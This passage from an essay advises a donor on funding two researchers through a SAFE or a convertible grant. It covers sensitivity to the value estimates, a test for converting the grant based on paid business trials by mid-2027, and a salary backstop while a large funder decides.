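Overconfidence about M could make the donor careless about the terms. At an M of 3, a plain SAFE averages 1.08, and the donor might not bother with a convertible grant. If the true M is 1.2, the SAFE is worth 0.72.

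The donor could also overestimate a. If venture funds would gladly back the product, a might be 0.3 rather than 0.6 in that half of the table. The convertible grant would then average about 0.98, and the alternative grant would score slightly higher. Before committing, the donor can ask a few early-stage investors to write down whether they would fund the pair today, and ask five likely customers what they would pay.

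The average of 1.17 also depends on the researchers choosing the right form. Founders can easily persuade themselves that customers are about to appear. If they start a company in four out of ten cases where there is no real product, the average falls to 0.99.

So the donor and the researchers should agree on a test before the donor sends any money. For example, the money could convert only if two businesses with no ties to the founders have each paid at least $10,000 for a trial by 30 June 2027, and otherwise stay a gift. The agreement should also fix the price cap now, while nobody knows whether there is a business.

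The researchers also need to know that choosing a nonprofit won't leave them without salaries in July. *we need unhobbled donors* says large funders are reasonably good at giving second and third grants to groups with a track record, but can struggle to support new projects. Since a decision may take up to six months, the donor could introduce the pair to a large funder in January and set aside $50,000 to cover any gap in salaries.

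At the June review, the donor should read the trial contracts as well as count them. If both businesses mainly paid to find out which coding agent works fastest, the researchers have found customers for a different product. The donor should then leave the money as a gift and let the researchers publish the original method.
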